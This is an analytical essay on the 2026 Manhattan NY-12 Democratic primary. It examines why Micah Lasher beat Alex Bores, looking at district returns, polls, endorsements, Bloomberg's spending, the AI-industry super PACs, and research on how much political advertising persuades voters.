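The election board reports the congressional vote by Assembly districts (ADs), which are the areas used to elect members of the lower house of the state legislature. Voters in eight ADs cast votes in this primary.

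| Assembly districts | Leader | Lead over the other |
|---|---|---|
| 67 and 69, on the West Side | Lasher | 6,293 votes |
| *AD 69, Lasher's own* | Lasher | *about 15 points* |
| The other six | Bores | 1,990 votes |
| *AD 73, Bores's own* | Bores | *about 2 points* |
| All eight | Lasher | 4,303 votes |

To win, Bores had to cut his West Side deficit by more than two-thirds, or more than triple his lead everywhere else.

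The weak result in his own district is the most surprising figure here. He had represented it for three and a half years, while Lasher had been in the Assembly for only a year and a half. Competition from other East Siders may explain some of the weak result. Schlossberg grew up on the Upper East Side, and Chris Diep, a minor candidate, also came from there. Before the vote, the political consultant Hank Sheinkopf said in Our Town's *Will NY-12’s Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026) that having several East Side candidates in the race would probably help Lasher. But Lasher also faced local competition, from the West Siders Schwalbe, Laura Dunn and Patrick Timmins, and he still won his side of Central Park easily.

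### The forecast and the early vote

The day before the election, the analyst Michael Lange, in *Predicting Every Block in New York City's Three Closest Congressional Races*, forecast 45% for Lasher, 37% for Bores, 10% for Schlossberg and 7% for Conway. He relied partly on what he called the oldest rule in Manhattan politics, that the West Side candidate always beats the East Side candidate.

The recent evidence for that rule is Nadler's win over Maloney in 2022 and the 2025 race for Manhattan borough president, in which Brad Hoylman-Sigal of the West Side beat Keith Powers of the East Side. Sheinkopf attributed the pattern to the district's lines, which he said favoured the West Side, where Democrats vote more heavily. Bores replied that Nadler had carried both sides of the park in 2022, which makes that race poor evidence of neighbourhood loyalty. He told Our Town that voters were tired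 of hearing they should choose "based on geography or decaying political machines".

Two elections can't establish an "always", but the early vote did favour the West Side. Over nine days of early voting, Lange counted 38,340 ballots in the district, a little over a third of the eventual total. The median early voter was 63 years old, and nearly half were over 65. The Upper West Side cast 39% of these ballots and the Upper East Side 29%, although the two had been almost level in the mayoral primary a year earlier. (Elsewhere in the same article, Lange gives the West Side's lead as twelve points.)

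Lasher's run for Congress probably helped bring out voters in his own Assembly district, AD 69, because it left his seat there open. Eli Northrup, a public defender backed by Mayor Zohran Mamdani, and Stephanie Ruskay, a rabbi, fought a hard primary for it. Lange found that polling sites in AD 69 had kept between 70% and 87% of their 2025 turnout, while early voting across the congressional district was at 60% of its 2025 level.

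However, turnout alone explains little of the final margin. A ten-point lead in the early vote amounts to about 3,800 ballots. If those voters preferred Lasher by 15 points, as his home district did, they added fewer than 600 votes to his lead. Bores would still have lost with an extra 3,800 ballots from the Upper East Side. If those voters had split as his own district did, he would have gained fewer than 80 votes on Lasher.

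Lange had thought that Bores needed two of three things: high turnout among younger professionals, a surge on the Upper East Side large enough to cancel the West Side's advantage, and real inroads on the West Side. The certified count suggests that a surge on the East Side would have helped him little unless the additional voters favoured him much more than their neighbours did. The East Side had enough voters to matter, but his margin there was too small.

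The forecast got the winner and the broad geography right, but it predicted a margin of eight points and the actual margin was four. Lange left no share for Schwalbe, who became well known only near the end of the race and took 7%. As a West Sider, she may have taken more votes from Lasher than from Bores, though that is a guess. Lange predicted that Bores would get 45% of the votes cast for the two leaders, and he got 47%, which is a small error for this kind of forecast. In the same article, Lange wrongly predicted that Representative Adriano Espaillat would win his primary further north.

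### The officials and the clubs

Nadler endorsed Lasher on February 9, 2026, according to Ballotpedia. Hochul, the city comptroller Mark Levine, Hoylman-Sigal and the West Side council member Gale Brewer also supported him. Lasher, 44, was in his first Assembly term but had been Bloomberg's director of state legislative affairs, chief of staff to the state attorney general and Hochul's policy director.

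Lasher also had a long record in the neighbourhood. His campaign's *Platform and Policies* credits him with helping to create two public schools in the district and mentions that he chaired the Riverside Park Conservancy. Many West Side voters would have known him, or known someone who did, before they saw an ad.

In *The New York City Race Where the Establishment Won*, Walsh (2026) gives most of the credit for Lasher's victory to the Upper West Side's political clubs, local associations of Democratic activists that endorse candidates and supply volunteers. She names the Upper West Side Democrats, the Broadway Democrats and the Three Parks Independent Democrats. She also describes co-op buildings and housing projects whose residents hold political meetings in basement community rooms. In her view, national groups are now trying to build this kind of "relational organizing", in which people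 persuade others they already know, and the West Side has been doing it for at least 60 years.

Walsh lives on the Upper West Side and was happy with the result, and she doesn't estimate how many voters the clubs reached. Her explanation does fit the map, because television and streaming ads reached people on both sides of the park, while the clubs she names were on the side where Lasher built his lead. But an older electorate that had voted for Nadler for decades might have followed his endorsement without the clubs, and the returns cannot show whether the clubs made a difference.

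Lasher's ties to Jewish institutions probably helped as well. The Forward's *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (2026) calls the district the most Jewish in the country and cites a 2024 study that put its population at 23.3% Jewish. Lasher, who is Jewish, thanked "the rabbis and Jewish community leaders" in his victory speech. He had introduced a bill to restrict protests outside houses of worship.

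On policy, though, these voters had little reason to prefer Lasher to Bores. Bores supported the same bill, and both men called themselves pro-Israel while opposing Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Of the four leading candidates, only Schlossberg wanted to block weapons sales to Israel.

The two also agreed on most other subjects. The Fordham Observer reported that at a forum in March, both supported congestion pricing, more public transport, and wind and solar power. When two candidates take such similar positions, voters have more reason to judge them by their experience and endorsements. Tara Innes, a Lasher volunteer from Stuyvesant Town, told Campbell and Wuthmann (2026), in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, that he was "the most knowledgeable on policy" and would be the most effective. One volunteer may not represent his voters, but her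 reasons match the case his endorsers were making.

Many of the city's labour unions endorsed Bores, as did Maloney. The Forward described his supporters as a mix of pro-Israel moderates and progressive groups critical of Israel, whom he had brought together by promising to be tough on AI companies. But he lacked the support of Mamdani, the city's most influential progressive.

Mayor Mamdani lived and voted in the district but endorsed nobody in its primary. He endorsed candidates in three other House primaries in the city. All three won, and two of them defeated sitting members of Congress. Lasher, who had the most establishment support in his race, did not have to face a candidate backed by the mayor.

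### What Bloomberg paid for

Bloomberg endorsed Lasher on March 12. The next day, Newser's *Bloomberg Plans to Dump Major Money in Key NYC House Race* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that Bloomberg planned to put roughly $5 million into a super PAC supporting Lasher, his former aide. By the primary he had doubled that to $10 million. Lasher's campaign had raised about $2.5 million by the end of 2025, according to Particle News.

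The super PAC was called Stand for New York, and West Side Spirit identified Bloomberg as its only funder. The group planned to spend the money on mail, television and digital ads.

The *Media* page on Micah Lasher's campaign site showed what the campaign wanted such ads to tell voters, as a similar page did for Bores's campaign. It presented Lasher as having spent his career making government work and named Nadler, Bloomberg and Hochul as leaders who trusted him. The page began with an apology of sorts, explaining that he had written legislation against super PAC spending because he believed "pages like this shouldn't exist".

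Bloomberg's stated reasons for backing Lasher concerned his past work. PoliticsNY's *NY-12 Congress primary* (2026) reported that Bloomberg praised Lasher's proven experience in government, and Particle News adds that he cited Lasher's negotiations with Albany and work on gun safety. Lasher had handled the city's business with the state legislature for Bloomberg and had served on the board of Everytown, the gun safety group Bloomberg helped found. The reported reasons do not mention AI, so there is no good basis for treating the $10 million as coming from a third side in the industry's dispute.

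Much of this money was spent before most of the money for Bores. City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026) reported totals of more than $7.5 million for Lasher, more than $6.3 million for Bores and more than $4.1 million against Bores around the time of the June 4 debate. Early voting began nine days later, so some of the district's most reliable voters were already casting ballots during the late surge of spending for Bores.

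Outside groups spent little on attacking Lasher. City & State counted only $129,000 against him by early June. Campbell and Wuthmann put all outside spending in the race at just over $39 million, and the AI-related money and Bloomberg's $10 million account for nearly $38 million of that. Attacks on Lasher therefore cost at most a little over $1 million. Bores faced $8 million of hostile advertising, while his own allies spent their money on praising him and very little on attacking Lasher, his main rival.

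Lange expected Bloomberg's endorsement to be an "effective counter" to Bores among the professionals who liked Bores's expertise on AI, because the former mayor was still very popular in the district. The near-tie in AD 73 is consistent with that, but a simpler possible explanation is that Schlossberg took votes from Bores there.

Bloomberg's help was awkward for Lasher, whose platform promised to refuse corporate PAC money and reduce the influence of big donors. A super PAC funded by one individual did not break that promise, since it gave nothing to his campaign. But Lasher spent the last weeks of the race attacking Bores for having rich outside supporters while Bloomberg, a billionaire, was paying for ads supporting Lasher.

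### Where Lasher and Bores differed on AI

Lasher and Bores agreed on the RAISE Act, the law that made Bores a target. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists Lasher first among the bill's co-sponsors, which suggests that he signed on early. Co-sponsoring it was neither unusual nor politically risky, since 46 members eventually did so, including three Republicans, according to LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06453*. Lasher also supported the one-year moratorium on new data centers that Bores had co-sponsored.

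Lasher even claimed to have the stronger record. In the first 30 seconds of his opening answer on June 4, he said he was the only candidate on the stage who had "voted consistently for regulation of artificial intelligence". Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard* explains the basis for this claim, citing Politico's report that Bores was often the only Democrat to vote against Lasher's bills, including some on AI. Those bills would have required the state to study AI's effect on jobs, limited the use of AI in bank lending and in hiring, and protected health data. Bores usually objected that they were too broad.

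The writer of that article had hosted a fundraiser for Lasher and concluded that Bores would be "one more big tech booster" in Congress. Bores's other bills make that hard to accept. He was the lead sponsor of a proposed AI consumer protection act, according to the New York State Assembly's *Sponsored Legislation*. LegiPlex's *Alex Bores Authored & Sponsored Legislation* shows that he also co-sponsored a bill against algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of people by automated systems. That bill would have required independent audits of high-risk AI systems and let private citizens sue, which the RAISE Act does not.

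The disagreement was therefore fairly narrow. Lasher was willing to vote for broad rules on AI in everyday decisions such as loans and hiring, and Bores wanted some of them drafted more tightly. Neither man's votes showed opposition to safety rules for the most powerful models.

Lasher and Bores differed much more in how much attention they gave AI. In April 2026 Lasher's platform had twelve sections, on subjects from child care to foreign policy, and none was about AI. Bores had built his campaign around AI, with his eight-part plan and his AI dividend. A voter who wanted a member of Congress to spend years writing AI law had good reason to choose Bores.

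The candidates' public arguments about AI were mostly about who would be free to regulate it. Lasher pointed to the super PACs and to Bores's "A" rating from a group that promotes cryptocurrency. Bores answered that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won. After the debate, Lasher accused him of "perpetrating a fraud on the voters". Lasher also used Bores's old job against him, as Think Big had done since January. "I chose public service. You chose Palantir," he said in a June debate, Goldiner reported in *NY's 12th District candidates Lasher, Bores and Schlossberg spar over AI*.

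Almost three-quarters of the votes in the primary went to two men whose names were on the RAISE Act. Lasher supported regulating AI, so his win cannot be read as a vote against regulation. The result is better evidence about whether a candidate can win a Democratic primary by making AI his main subject. On the eve of the vote, Lange said "I don't think we're there yet", though he expected it to be possible by the next election cycle. Even that evidence is unclear, because a Democrat who wanted strict AI rules but distrusted the industry's money could have seen Lasher as the safer choice.

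## Whether the spending changed the vote

The AI-funded attacks may have cost Bores votes. If so, voters who saw the ads should have thought worse of him, and he should have done worse than similar candidates who weren't attacked. The attacks may instead have raised his support by making him better known. In that case he should have gained more than his rivals after the ads began, especially among voters who knew who was paying for them. Or the spending on the two sides may have made little net difference.

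The final vote would look the same whether the ads for and against Bores both worked and cancelled out or neither set persuaded many people. In the first case, either side would have lost ground by stopping its ads, while in the second, both sides could have saved their money.

The ads could have cost Bores votes while Leading the Future's campaign as a whole gained him some, because the campaign brought him national coverage and gave groups on the other side a reason to spend. Whether "the attacks" hurt him therefore depends on whether the term means the ads alone or the whole campaign.

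### What the polls found

In early March, Public First Action and Leading the Future each gave Transformer a poll. Public First Action's had Bores in first place with 20%. Leading the Future's had him at 11%, well behind Jack Schlossberg's 23%. City & State (2026) reported that a third poll, for George Conway's campaign, also put Bores at 11%. Brad Carson of Public First said that Leading the Future had spent nearly $2 million on smearing Bores, "and the result is that he's leading the primary". But Bores led Lasher by only one point in Public First Action's poll, well within the margin of error, and even a clear lead would not have shown what effect the ads had.

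The pollsters did their interviews within nine days of each other, so Bores's support probably didn't change much between the polls. Chance is also unlikely to explain a nine-point gap between samples of 500 and 608 people. But the polls used different methods. Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), the poll that favoured Bores, reached two-thirds of its sample by text message and asked for opinions of each candidate before asking about the vote. Conway's pollster telephoned its sample, according to GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026). Such differences can matter a lot when about a third of voters are undecided. Sponsors also choose which polls to release, and each of the AI groups released one that suited its case.

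There is some doubt about who paid for the poll that showed Bores ahead. Briefly's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress* attributes it to DREAM NYC, not to Public First Action. Both groups wanted Bores to win, so which one paid makes little difference to how reliable the figures are.

Later polls had a wider range of sponsors. Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) does not name a client, but it asked voters what they had recently heard about Bores and no one else. In April the Grand Penn Community Alliance commissioned a poll that was partly about rebuilding Penn Station. Honan's *Polling Results* (2026) summarises it. Emerson College Polling (2026) surveyed the district in May for the television station PIX11. The last public poll was by the Siena Research Institute for AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, and covered only Democrats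 aged 50 or over. The table also includes polls by Tavern Research and by Schoen Cooperman, Leading the Future's pollster.

| Interviews | Pollster and known sponsor | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 300 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
| February 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman, for Leading the Future | 300 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
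| February 25–March 2 | GQR, for Conway | 500 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| February 26–27 | Public Policy Polling, for a group supporting Bores | 608 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
| March 9–13 | Hart Research Associates | 404 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 28% |
| April 16–22 | Honan, for Grand Penn Community Alliance | 300 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| May 6–9 | Hart Research | 400 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
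| May 11–15 | Tavern Research | 910 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
| May 12–14 | GQR | 500 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | at most 20% |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College Polling, for PIX11 | 425 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| May 27–June 1 | Siena, for AARP (ages 50 and over) | 416 | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% | 21% |
| *June 23* | *Certified result* | *107,890 votes* | *35%* | *39%* | *11%* | *6%* | |

### Why Bores's rise does not prove a backfire

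After the vote, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the spending had backfired. He said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

No poll in the table shows where Bores stood before Leading the Future got involved. The earliest, which had him at 9%, dates from February, almost two months after the first attack ad. The same poll had Lasher at 8%. By the final count, Lasher had gained 31 points and Bores 26. Leading the Future did not attack Lasher, so something else must have lifted him, and some of the same things probably lifted Bores. As the field narrowed, voters left Schlossberg and Conway, whose combined support fell from 39% in that poll to 17% in the final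 count. Many undecided voters also had to choose a candidate.

Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, which Calvin took as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible. That is weak evidence, because the group also had little reason to celebrate a winner who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

Several other things happened between February and June that could have helped Bores. National news outlets took an interest in him, super PACs ran ads supporting him, unions endorsed him, and his own campaign began running ads on May 11. Some of these resulted from the attacks and some would have happened anyway. The polls were too far apart in time to show the effect of each one.

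Comparing polls by the same firm removes some of the noise. Hart Research had Bores at 19% in March and 21% in early May. Between those polls he launched his AI dividend and spent an hour and a half on Ezra Klein's podcast, and his own ads had not yet started. The comparison doesn't show the coverage winning him many votes in the district. Lasher gained six points in the same polls. GQR, however, had Bores rising from 11% to 26% between its two polls and Lasher rising from 11% to 23%. Its second poll also had fewer undecided voters, which would raise most candidates' figures.

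Forecasts of the race have the same problem. In March, prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, had Lasher well ahead, although no poll in the table up to then had him in first place. By late April they gave him a 45% chance, with 30% for Bores and 25% for Schlossberg. Eric Neyman put Lasher at 55%, Bores at 30% and Schlossberg at 15%. He had put Bores at 20% in October, and he attributed the increase partly to coverage of the attacks but mostly to several small changes in his view of the race. The increase reflects what a well-informed supporter believed about the attacks and isn't evidence that the belief was right.

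### Better known but less liked

In March, West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* (2026) reported that Bores thought the attack ads were helping his name recognition. Two polls from that time suggest he was better known than Lasher, but not in a way that helped him.

In the Public Policy Polling survey, Bores and Lasher each had a favourable rating from 25% of voters, but 19% had an unfavourable opinion of Bores and 9% of Lasher. Two weeks later, a Hart Research Associates poll found positive ratings of 37% for each man, and negative ratings of 17% for Bores and 6% for Lasher. In both polls, about ten points more voters had an opinion of Bores than of Lasher, and the whole difference was in unfavourable opinions.

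This fits the view that the attacks hurt Bores better than the view that they backfired. Voters had noticed the criticism. When Public Policy Polling asked what people had recently seen, heard or read about Bores, 56% said it was mostly negative and only 9% said it was mostly positive. Those impressions could also have come from news coverage, since Bloomberg Law had reported the complaint about sexual comments at Palantir two weeks earlier. By the time of the poll, Think Big had spent about three times as much as Bores's supporters, but that balance later reversed.

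However, voters' opinions of Bores depended on more than whether they had heard bad things about him. Among both voters aged 45 or under and those over 65, 58% had heard mostly negative things, but the younger group liked him by 40% to 10% while the older group disliked him by 26% to 15%. Younger voters may have discounted the attacks, read more of the coverage about who was paying for them, or liked having a 35-year-old candidate.

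The best polling evidence that the attacks backfired comes from voters who knew all four leading candidates. Hart Research found Bores ahead of Lasher by 38% to 24% in this group, compared with 19% to 14% among all voters. He probably would not have led in this group if the attacks had ruined his reputation with everyone who heard them. His supporters were also the most committed, with 56% backing him strongly. But only 43% of the sample knew enough about Lasher to rate him, so at most about 175 people could have known all four candidates. People who follow a House primary closely in March may also be inclined to like a technically trained legislator, regardless of the attacks.

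In Honan's April poll, opinion of Bores was evenly divided, at 42% favourable and 42% unfavourable. This is weak evidence of further damage, because Lasher's figures were 38% and 38% at a time when nobody was spending much to attack him. It is much more likely that Honan's poll produced more unfavourable answers about everyone than that Lasher's reputation had collapsed in six weeks.

Bores polled worse among women than among men in both February and mid-May. He had 29% of men and 13% of women in February, and 27% of men and 15% of women in Emerson's mid-May poll. His campaign had publicly asked for his message to reach women, especially those over 55, but the advertising had not closed the gap by then.

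### What happened after most of the money arrived

Public polling stopped just as the spending rose sharply. About half of the spending on attacks and roughly 70% of the spending on support came after June 4, so the election result is the only measure of its effect.

The polls included undecided voters, so their raw percentages are hard to compare with the result. Bores's share of the combined support for him and Lasher is a better measure. It averaged about 52% in the four May polls that covered adults of all ages and fell to 47% in the June vote, while his supporters were outspending Think Big by more than three to one.

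Not all of that drop should be attributed to the attacks. Bores's share was already 48% in Emerson's poll, the last of the four. The pollsters may also have expected too young an electorate. Jewish Insider (2026) reported that the campaign manager for Representative Dan Goldman, who was running in a neighbouring district, accused Emerson of assuming the same turnout that Zohran Mamdani had inspired in 2025. Goldman's campaign had a motive to complain because he was far behind in Emerson's poll, and he did lose. But the criticism may be partly right for Bores's district, where the median early voter was 63. Among the voters aged 50 or over whom Siena interviewed for AARP, Bores had only 40% of the two men's combined support. An older turnout than expected could therefore explain much of the drop without any voter changing sides.

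### What experiments say about political ads

Researchers have measured the effect of campaigning in other races by choosing at random who receives a message. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, most on mail, phone calls or visits to voters' homes. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. When early contact did change minds, the effect usually faded before the election.

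Survey experiments can test the ads themselves. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 of them during the 2016 presidential campaign, testing 49 real ads on 34,000 people. Some participants saw campaign ads and others saw an unrelated commercial, and then they answered questions about the candidates. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), the researchers reported that the ads moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on how people planned to vote was about 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Attack ads were about as effective as positive ones, and ads from outside groups about as effective as ads from candidates.

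John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied television ads in elections from 2000 to 2018 in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022). The ads had much larger effects in races for lower offices, including the House, than in presidential races, where the candidates are unusually well known. The study estimated these effects by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar people may see very different numbers of ads, and by using changes over time. The ads worked mainly by changing people's minds, not by getting more of a party's supporters to vote.

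The effect of ads also depends on when they run. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomize where and when its ads ran. Their *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) found that the heaviest advertising raised Perry's support by roughly five points, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. If ads in Manhattan faded as quickly, Think Big's January spot about ICE had little direct effect on votes in June. Ads that ran during early voting and in the final days would have mattered far more.

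### Who the ads seemed to come from

Bores's strategy depended on voters learning who had paid for the attacks, and some research supports it. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that an attack from an unknown group could be more effective than the same attack from a candidate, and that telling people about the group's donors reduced the attack's influence. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky reached a similar conclusion about disclosure in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013).

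The name "Think Big" gave voters no sign of the group's ties to AI or Andreessen Horowitz, so they would discount its ads only if they learned of those ties from the news, Bores or his supporters. Tom Smith, a volunteer who campaigned for Bores on the street, describes both outcomes. One woman showed him a full-page newspaper attack ad and insisted it was an article, even after he pointed out the line naming who had paid for it. About half a dozen other voters decided to vote for Bores within roughly thirty seconds of hearing that a major Trump donor was funding the attacks.

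Smith concluded that the ads "definitely sway some people". A colleague of his had met a woman in Stuyvesant Town who was unlikely to vote for Bores because of Palantir and Anthropic, but who seemed to be leaning towards him after a ten-minute explanation. Volunteers for a candidate are not neutral, and they only hear from people who stop to talk. Still, these stories suggest how the same ads could cost Bores votes among people who believed them and win him votes among people who learned where they came from. The first group was probably much larger, because a volunteer can talk to only a few people an hour.

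The effect of negative ads also depends on the number of candidates. In *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (2023), Vincenzo Galasso, Tommaso Nannicini and Salvatore Nunnari studied attacks in an Italian mayoral race and a fictional campaign. They found that a third candidate, neither the attacker nor the target, gained most because voters punished the attacker. In Manhattan the attacker was not on the ballot, so voters who disliked the negative ads had no candidate to punish. Lasher could gain from any damage to Bores without paying for the ads.

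### Why a primary is different

Most of this research concerns general elections, where voters can rely on party labels. In a primary, every candidate belongs to the same party. Kalla and Broockman excluded primaries from their conclusion for this reason, and found signs that campaigns could persuade primary voters. Voters also know less about candidates in primaries. In March, 57% of Hart Research Associates' sample could not rate Lasher, who went on to win.

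Two other Democratic primaries in 2026 suggest how much super PAC spending can shift support in these conditions. In New Jersey's 12th district, Adam Hamawy rose from 5% to 19% in his campaign's own polling after a super PAC supporting him bought a burst of ads (Fox, 2026, *Hamawy ahead of splintered field with 19%, poll finds*). In Iowa's Senate primary, Josh Turek trailed Zach Wahls by about 15 points before a super PAC spent about $10 million to support him, and he won by about 25. Smith calculated that the money moved the margin by 75,000 votes, at about $130 per vote, but thought $200 was more realistic because other things had probably helped Turek too.

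Those prices cannot apply to Manhattan, because at $200 a vote, Think Big's $8.2 million would have moved the margin by about 41,000 votes, more than Bores received in total. Smith himself expected ads to have less effect in Manhattan, where they cost much more. Both examples also compare polls before and after a wave of ads, the same weak method that makes it look as if the ads backfired when Bores rose.

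By contrast, Carrick Flynn, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, lost a 2022 congressional primary in Oregon despite about $12 million of outside support, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried. Andrea Salinas had less than $2 million and won about twice as many votes. Money seems to help most when it introduces voters to a candidate they are ready to like, and additional spending can't do that once they know the candidate. By June 2026 most people likely to vote in Manhattan must have heard of Bores.

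### How many votes it would have taken

Lasher won by 4,303 votes, so Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. That is 2% of the 107,890 votes cast. If the attacks only moved Bores's supporters to Schlossberg or others besides Lasher, they would have had to move 4,304 people, or 4%, to change the result.

The average effect in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments, 0.7 points, would be about 755 votes, roughly a third of the 2,152. But the experiments measured effects immediately after people watched a little advertising in a presidential race, while Manhattan voters had months of advertising. Think Big alone spent about $76 per vote cast, and outside groups of all kinds spent more than $360 per vote. The experiments provide little evidence about spending at that level, where each additional ad should have less effect but the total effect could still be larger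 than 0.7 points.

Think Big's ads did not have to be very effective to decide the race. They needed to take one vote off Bores's margin for every $1,900 spent. Shortly before the primary, Smith guessed that a $3,500 donation to Bores's campaign would gain about four votes, or one for every $875. If the attack ads worked at that rate, they took about 9,300 votes off his margin, more than twice the number he lost by.

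But at the same price per vote, the $19.7 million that groups spent to support him would have gained him about 22,500 votes, and without any AI money he would have lost by about 17,500 votes, or 16 points. That is hard to believe, because he was roughly level with Lasher in early May, before the groups had spent most of the money. The later ads on both sides must have been much less effective than Smith's price implies.

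The attacks could have outweighed the support only if a dollar spent against Bores moved about 2.4 times as many votes as a dollar spent for him. Coppock and colleagues found no such advantage for attack ads. The attacks could still have had the larger effect if the supporting ads had stopped winning him more votes well before the spending ended.

The attacks may therefore have lost Bores the seat, in the sense that he could quite possibly have gained two points from Lasher if Leading the Future had spent nothing and his own supporters had spent just as much. But his supporters would probably have spent far less without Leading the Future to oppose, and he would have had less national coverage. It is much less likely that he would have done better with no AI money on either side. He would still have faced Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher, with little outside help.

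The public polls of the race were too small to reliably detect a two-point change in a candidate's support. To have an 80% chance of detecting one, a pollster would need to interview about 9,000 people before the change and another 9,000 after it. The largest public poll had 910 respondents.

### Whether voters cared about AI

Even if the ads changed votes, the voters may not have been thinking about AI. The national Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had grown more than any other issue's. Rogelberg also cites a March NBC News poll in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but Adam Kovacevich told her, "I just am not convinced that AI is a top priority for voters."

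Siena's poll for AARP comes closest to a local ranking of issues. It asked Democrats aged 50 or over which issue mattered most to their vote in the primary. Threats to democracy came first with 49%, followed by the cost of living with 9% and jobs and the economy with 8%. AI was not on the list, so the poll cannot show how many would have chosen it. The answers may explain why Bores talked so much about Trump's donors, since doing so tied a dispute over AI law to the issue that about half of these voters put first. Similarly, in the quickest of the conversations Smith described, hearing who was paying for the attacks won people over.

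Voters who cared about AI had trouble using it to choose between the two leading candidates. When a writer for *The New Yorker* asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, Bores could not. House primaries rarely have exit polls, and no pollster appears to have published one for this race or asked the district's voters afterwards whether AI affected their choice.

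## What politicians and donors took from the result

No survey showed why Manhattan Democrats had voted as they did, so politicians and donors had to interpret Bores's four-point loss themselves. Within a few days, journalists and the people involved had offered several conflicting explanations.

### Who won

Politico declared that "Big Tech won the race," a claim Walsh quoted to dispute. NOTUS more cautiously called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. The argument for calling it a victory is that the group named one candidate seven months before the vote and spent $8.2 million against him, and he lost.

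But Lasher, the winner, supported AI rules. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". The Verge's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) called the contest a draw. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress took a similar view, telling Rogelberg that Leading the Future had failed to stop a candidate who favoured regulation and that the groups on the other side could not say they had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

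Calling the result a draw is generous to the side that spent more than twice as much as its opponent and lost. Brad Carson, who built the Public First network, told The Information that the result was a "tactical defeat", though he hoped it would win his group more support. His side had been readier to claim success before the vote. In The New Republic's *Inside the Massive AI Spending War in New York's Primary*, a spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy PAC said that a two-way race between the RAISE Act's author and one of its co-sponsors proved Leading the Future's plan had backfired. By that standard, the plan had failed whichever of the two men won.

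The Information argued that Leading the Future had won a Pyrrhic victory, getting the outcome it wanted but turning a quiet race into national news and making voters more likely to think about AI in November. Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist, told the publication that AI was now "a litmus test for other candidates". The Information's account probably exaggerates how quiet the race would have been. An open seat in Manhattan, with a Kennedy on the ballot and $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, would have attracted reporters anyway.

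Walsh thought the race had not really been about AI. In her view, Lasher was never Big Tech's candidate, local organising won him the seat, and the AI war was a story the media "told itself". She may well be right about why people voted as they did. But politicians in other states know the race mostly from media coverage, so even a mistaken story could influence what they do.

Lasher and Bores agreed on most questions of AI law, so replacing one with the other gained Leading the Future little in Congress. The $8.2 million was worth spending mainly if it changed what other politicians did.

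### What Leading the Future and Bores said afterwards

When Axios asked about the defeat, Josh Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". He had used nearly the same words in May, so the result does not seem to have changed the group's message. He did not present the defeat as a warning, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read that restraint as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the loss.

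When Senator Sherrod Brown lost in Ohio in 2024, Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future took as its model, almost immediately announced that he would be leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts", according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Before the Manhattan vote, White expected the same there. She told NPR that whichever side won would use its victories as "a threat towards other candidates", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Leading the Future's statement to Axios was very different from Fairshake's and made no such threat. Lobbyists could still mention Bores in private meetings, though legislators who had followed the race would probably remember it anyway.

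Bores changed his account of what the race would teach other politicians. During the campaign, he warned that the spending would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). A week before the vote, the introduction to his essay in *The Nation* said the result would show every other politician whether anyone could check AI at all. On election night, he said the example set "was not the one the AI oligarchs intended", because they had learned how ready people were to push back.

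The first version gave people a reason to donate and vote, and the second gave other politicians a reason not to be afraid. In the same election-night statement, Bores said his opponents had spent over $10 million, but that was the amount Leading the Future had pledged, not the amount it reported spending.

### Whether other politicians backed down

If the deterrence argument is right, legislators who saw what happened to Bores will sponsor fewer or weaker AI bills. This is hard to check. Legislators who keep sponsoring AI bills can campaign on it, but those who drop a bill have no reason to announce it, so public statements will make deterrence look weaker than it is.

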